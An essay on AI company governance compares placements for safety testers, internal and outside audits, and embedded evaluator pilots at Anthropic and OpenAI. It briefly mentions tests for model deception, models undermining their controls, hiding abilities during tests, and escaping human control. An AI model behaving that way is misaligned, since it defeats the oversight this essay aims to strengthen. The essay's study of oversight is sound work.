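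Asking for limits carried some legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. If an executive wants to slow down, a company lawyer might now advise doing it alone and saying little about it.

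### Who gets heard

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", but the public heard about it only once he was leaving.

Even after leaving, people are not always free to talk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same year, gave up shares worth 85% of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI later released former staff from such agreements. Until then, the public was more likely to hear from people who could afford to lose their shares or felt strongly enough to give them up. Former employees also lose access to new evidence, so Robinson, who knows how OpenAI prepared 12 launches, will know less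 about later ones.

Successful warnings are easier to miss than failed ones. Suppose employees at one company raise 100 serious concerns in a year and managers deal properly with 95 of them. Two employees whose concerns were neglected resign and write about it. Outsiders would then know of two failures and no successes. They would know the same if managers had dealt properly with only 20 concerns, so they couldn't tell from the resignations how often the company handles concerns properly.

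Companies choose which of their successes to announce. OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to publicize their pauses when politicians and the public were asking whether anyone would slow down. An engineer who quietly persuaded a manager to fix a safeguard before a launch has no such reason, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid her to mention it.

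## Choosing where a safety evaluation function should sit

An AI company's directors may know little more than outsiders about how often the company deals properly with bad news. How much they learn depends partly on where the company places its model testers in the organization, which affects what the testers can see and who can overrule or dismiss them.

### Five possible placements

The table compares five placements. Its entries are judgements based on theory and on evidence about other organizations, because nobody has yet compared results at AI companies that placed the function differently.

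| Placement | Likely backers | Likely opponents | Access to information | Power to stop a release | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model team | Project owners, who get quick results and keep control of them | Safety staff elsewhere in the company, and regulators | The best, from the start of training | Only what the project owner allows | Testers soften their findings or look less hard |
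| Central risk function under an executive | The chief executive, who gets one view of every project, and compliance staff | Product heads who face delays | Good, if the executive insists on it | Strong if the executive can block a launch, weak if the executive only advises | The executive gives way before an important launch |
| Internal audit under the board | Directors, investors and regulators | Executives whose controls it examines | Broad on paper, but teams can be slow to help | Usually none, though it reports to people who have it | Auditors confirm that a test took place and miss that it was a bad test |
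| Board committee with its own staff | Independent directors, and officials who want somebody to hold responsible | The chief executive | Anything it knows to ask for | The strongest, if the company's rules grant it | It hears about problems late and relies on executives to explain them |
| Outside evaluators | Governments, safety researchers, and executives who want the public to believe them | Security staff and lawyers | Whatever the contract allows | None without a law, though they may be able to publish | The company narrows their access or doesn't invite them back |

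Testers inside the model team have the best access and the least independence. A tester who sits with the engineers will hear that a training run is behaving oddly long before anyone writes a report, but the launch she would delay may be her own manager's. Outside evaluators don't report to that manager, but they may never hear about the odd training run.

A company can ease this trade-off by separating testing from the release decision. Whoever makes that decision needs a clear report and the freedom to refuse. Testers need daily access to the model and its engineers, so they could work alongside the model team but report to a risk executive who has no launches to deliver. They could also send their results directly to a board committee.

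That committee needs its own staff. Directors meet only occasionally and can't read thousands of test transcripts, so without staff they depend on management's summary. OpenAI's board committee, for example, can halt a release, but it has to know there is a reason to.

A developer with 50 employees couldn't afford all these layers. It might do better to hire outside evaluators and have them report to its directors.

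### How many findings reach the board

Findings can get lost on the way up even when most managers are honest. Suppose a tester's finding has to go through three managers to reach the board, and each passes it on 80% of the time. The finding reaches the board about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Now suppose the tester also sends each finding to the board committee's staff, and this second route works 70% of the time, whatever the managers do. The board misses a finding only if both routes fail, which happens 0.49 × 0.3 ≈ 15% of the time, so about 85% of findings reach it.

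A finding has to be written down before any route can carry it, so if a fifth of findings go unrecorded, the figures fall to 41% with one route and 68% with two. The table compares adding a second route with other changes a company might make.

| Arrangement | Findings that arrive if staff record all of them | Findings that arrive if staff record four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Three managers | 51% | 41% |
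| Two managers | 64% | 51% |
| Three managers who each pass on 90% | 73% | 58% |
| Three managers and a second route | 85% | 68% |

With these invented numbers, the second route helps more than removing a manager or making all three more forthcoming. Opening a new channel is also easier than changing managers' habits.

The 85% is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the two routes fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose half the findings are routine and half are embarrassing. The managers pass on 86% of the routine findings and 17% of the embarrassing ones, which still averages about 51%. The second route delivers 95% and 45%, which still averages 70%. Together the two routes deliver 99% of the routine findings but only 54% of the embarrassing ones, which executives would rather the board didn't see. The overall rate is then 77%, not 85%.

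The two routes are especially likely to fail together if the same executive sets the pay of everyone on them. The second route should therefore run through people that executive can't reward or dismiss. Even then, the board may not act on a finding that reaches it.

### The case for internal audit

Internal audit could provide that second route. Schuett argues that auditors who report to the board could find weaknesses in a company's risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. They would check whether the company had chosen sensible tests, run them when its policy required, and told the right people the results. They wouldn't have to repeat the tests themselves, such as a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

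Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. These studies come from other industries, and good management might explain both the good auditors and the good results. Schuett also accepts that audits would slow companies down, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognize bad practices.

Gomez and colleagues turn the idea into design choices, starting with what the auditors should examine. They compare three levels, summarized in the table.

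| Level | What auditors check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful answers | Quickly, as users find new ways round the filters | High | High |
| The systems around it | Access controls, monitoring, incident response, and protection against theft of the model | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
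| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and how warnings reach them | Slowly | Low | Low |

Companies will probably accept governance audits most easily, because they cost the least and seldom delay a launch. But auditors could approve a well-designed release committee that bases its decisions on worthless tests. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining the levels so that auditors can notice this problem, though doing so would cost the most.

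A governance audit could also measure how many findings fail to reach the board. The auditors might pick 20 serious test results from the past year and trace each one from the tester's notes to the board's papers. If only ten reached the board, the directors would know they had a problem. The auditors would also need to interview testers in private, since tracing written results can't reveal findings that nobody recorded.

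Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed staff, in which the company employs a chief audit executive and brings in outside specialists where its own auditors lack the skills. The chief audit executive could see the most sensitive material, while the specialists would see only what they needed. The function loses some independence this way, because the person with the most access works for the company.

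How often the auditors should visit depends on what they are checking. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases between visits. A yearly audit may be enough for a company's decision-making rules, which change slowly, but the safeguards on a particular model need checking much more often.

The last choice is what the auditors may see. Policies and organization charts are the easiest to hand over, followed by internal reports and descriptions of controls. Interviews, incident records, code and system logs are more sensitive. An auditor who saw only policies and formal reports would know what was supposed to happen at the company but little about what actually happened.

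### Four grades of outside audit

A company's internal auditors may satisfy its directors, but the public has less reason to trust them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify developers' claims about safety and security, using secure access to non-public information. Besides released products, the auditors would examine the whole organization, including how staff use unreleased models, how well the company protects its secrets, and how it makes safety decisions.

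*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits to continuous checks that could withstand attempts to deceive the auditors. Higher levels justify more confidence in the findings. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Grades would make it harder for a company to describe a two-week review in the same terms as a year-long investigation. They would also give customers, insurers and regulators a specific level to ask for. If most developers reached the second level, a developer still at the first would have to explain why, much as a firm without cost accounts would in Hanson's example.

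The higher levels aren't ready for use, and the proposal calls for technical work to make them possible. It also calls for more auditors, stronger incentives for companies to hire them, and quality standards to keep audits from becoming box-ticking. Those aims could conflict, because if the law created a sudden demand for audits, as Illinois's will from 2028, new firms might enter the market faster than anyone could check their competence.

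Payment is another difficulty, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the company paying for the audit. The proposal discusses alternatives to having that company pay. One solution would be for a regulator to collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. Developers could then no longer shop for a lenient auditor, but they would also have to admit people they hadn't chosen.

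### Evaluators who work inside the company

A periodic audit can miss what happens between visits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic's risk documents already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

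Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, making resident evaluators one of five principles for legislation. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would have to give the evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices and risk controls. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. If the government blocked a model, it would have to follow a defined procedure, so that officials couldn't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

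Amodei cites as a precedent the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

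Gyges is right that METR couldn't have stopped Anthropic from doing anything. Legislation like Amodei's could make the access permanent and put a government's power behind the findings. It would do less about the social ties, because few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them and many of those people know each other.

#### METR at Anthropic

The first results give some idea of what evaluators can do without formal power. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs and held about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast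 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing a way to build AI faster could increase the danger the report was about. But the redactions leave readers to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR had at least kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

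METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. This matters because Anthropic's policy uses a similar doubling as one test of whether a model is "highly capable", a label that can trigger an independent review.

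In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a good example of what outsiders can add, because the evaluators publicly disagreed with the company on a question it had an interest in answering one way. But their review came about 16 weeks after July 15, roughly the interval between major releases that Gomez and colleagues cite. A review that slow comes too late to inform the decision to release the model, though it can still correct the record.

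#### The pilots at OpenAI

Sam Altman had also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but OpenAI's first agreements gave them less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week study of the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The main terms are:

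- OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce can ask for more access. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI pays for computing but pays Transluce nothing.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.
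- The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full findings without redactions, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly.

These terms benefit the board more than the public. If a model in internal use behaves badly, the committee should hear about it from Transluce even though nobody outside will.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can explain publicly how the pilot's conditions limited its work.

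One of those conditions makes the pilot less useful as a second route for bad news. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a list of employees whom Apollo's staff may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. So an engineer who isn't on the list and doesn't trust her managers can't have that conversation without the company finding out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

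*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on December 4 that Nightingale's researchers think OpenAI's limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's promise but welcomes them because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily. Because the access is voluntary, OpenAI has no obligation to extend it.

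### Expertise, access and leaks

Engineers may object that auditors don't know enough to judge their work. The objection is strongest for tests of the model itself, since an accountant is unlikely to notice that a model has hidden an ability during a test. It's weaker for the other two levels, where an experienced auditor can check who had access to a system or whether a warning reached the board. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise as a requirement, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that tests must also be repeatable, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

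In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more serious objection, that nobody has enough expertise yet. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to verify. Talk of "auditing" therefore seems premature to her, and she wants companies to publish the evidence. Her argument is a good reason to distrust a simple pass mark, but insiders have no settled methods either, so it doesn't justify leaving the judgement to them. Auditors can still establish simpler facts, such as whether a company ran a test before or after the release.

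Evaluators who sit further from the model team also have less access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model do so too late. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo thinks tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier.

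Having evaluators work on site solves only part of the problem, as the approved list at OpenAI shows. It is better to agree in advance which records and people they can reach without a manager's permission. Transluce's right to publish refusals also helps, because an executive who refuses a request has to consider how the refusal will look.

Lawyers and security staff will worry about leaks, with good reason. A thief who copied a model could run it without its safeguards, and a rival could save months by learning how the developer trained it. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to limit the danger, such as letting auditors read sensitive files only in a secure room and for a limited time, and restricting more sensitive material to fewer people. OpenAI's evaluators will work on the company's premises.

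A company that already trusts 2,000 employees with a secret adds little risk by sharing it with six evaluators who have passed the same checks. But evaluators, unlike employees, may work for several competitors. METR is an evaluator at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could unintentionally carry a useful idea from one to the other. Separate teams and a waiting period between assignments would reduce that risk, though a small organization has few people to split into teams.

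### Safeguards that don't depend on goodwill

Any of the five placements can fail if it depends on an executive who wants to hear bad news. Some rules keep working after that executive leaves or changes their mind, although the evidence for them varies.

Tests that start automatically are probably the most promising, because nobody has to accuse a colleague by proposing one. The support comes from Hanson's theory, Google's account of its own post-mortems and the British Treasury's uplifts, none of which includes a comparison between teams with an automatic rule and similar teams without one. But the idea should carry over well to AI companies, whose computers already record when a training run passes a certain size and when staff first use a new model.

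The wording of the trigger matters, as it did in New York City, because a project owner could argue that a model isn't "significantly" more capable than the last one. Amodei's proposal ties risk assessments to the start of training and to internal use, which are harder to dispute. But a company might keep extending an old model's training and say it never started training a new one.

The evidence for fixed reporting dates is weaker. Park, Im and Keil's role-play suggests that a date in the near future might draw problems out sooner, but the surveys of project reviews show that formal procedures lapse easily. A reporting date therefore needs somebody who will ask questions when no report arrives. This carries over easily to AI projects, since a director needs no technical knowledge to notice a missing report. Quarterly reports would roughly match the pace of major releases. Serious findings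 would need a much shorter deadline, or staff could hold them back until the next report was due.

Board control over hiring, pay and dismissal has more research behind it, but the bank studies can't separate its effect from the effect of having a cautious board, and the experiments with auditors don't show that it makes reports more candid. The safest conclusion is that board control can protect a tester's job and budget. It could also help the company. If OpenAI's board committee had examined the evidence against the three safety researchers and approved their dismissals, colleagues would have had more reason to believe that the company wasn't punishing the researchers for raising concerns.

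Boards of AI companies need to consider how safety testers are paid, because many employees own shares. A head of testing with $3 million in shares would lose $150,000 on paper if her report delayed a launch and the price fell by 5%. Anthropic says outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but its own testers may well hold some. A board could pay testers in cash, or in shares they can't sell for several years, which would lose value if an unsafe release later caused a disaster.

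Publication makes bad news harder to hide, as when South Carolina's governor released the Bechtel report. The evidence for this is mostly individual cases. New York's missing audits and the success of NASA's confidential pilot reports suggest that people reveal less when they expect publicity. In the worked example, if fear of publicity raised the share of findings that go unrecorded from 20% to 40%, the share of all findings that reached the board by two routes would fall from 68% to 51%.

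An AI company could avoid much of that harm by keeping individual staff reports confidential and publishing the overall conclusions on a fixed date. It could also let evaluators state what they asked to see, what the company refused and whether redactions affected their findings. A regulator with the power to act could hold the full version and check whether the company had removed trade secrets or an embarrassing result.
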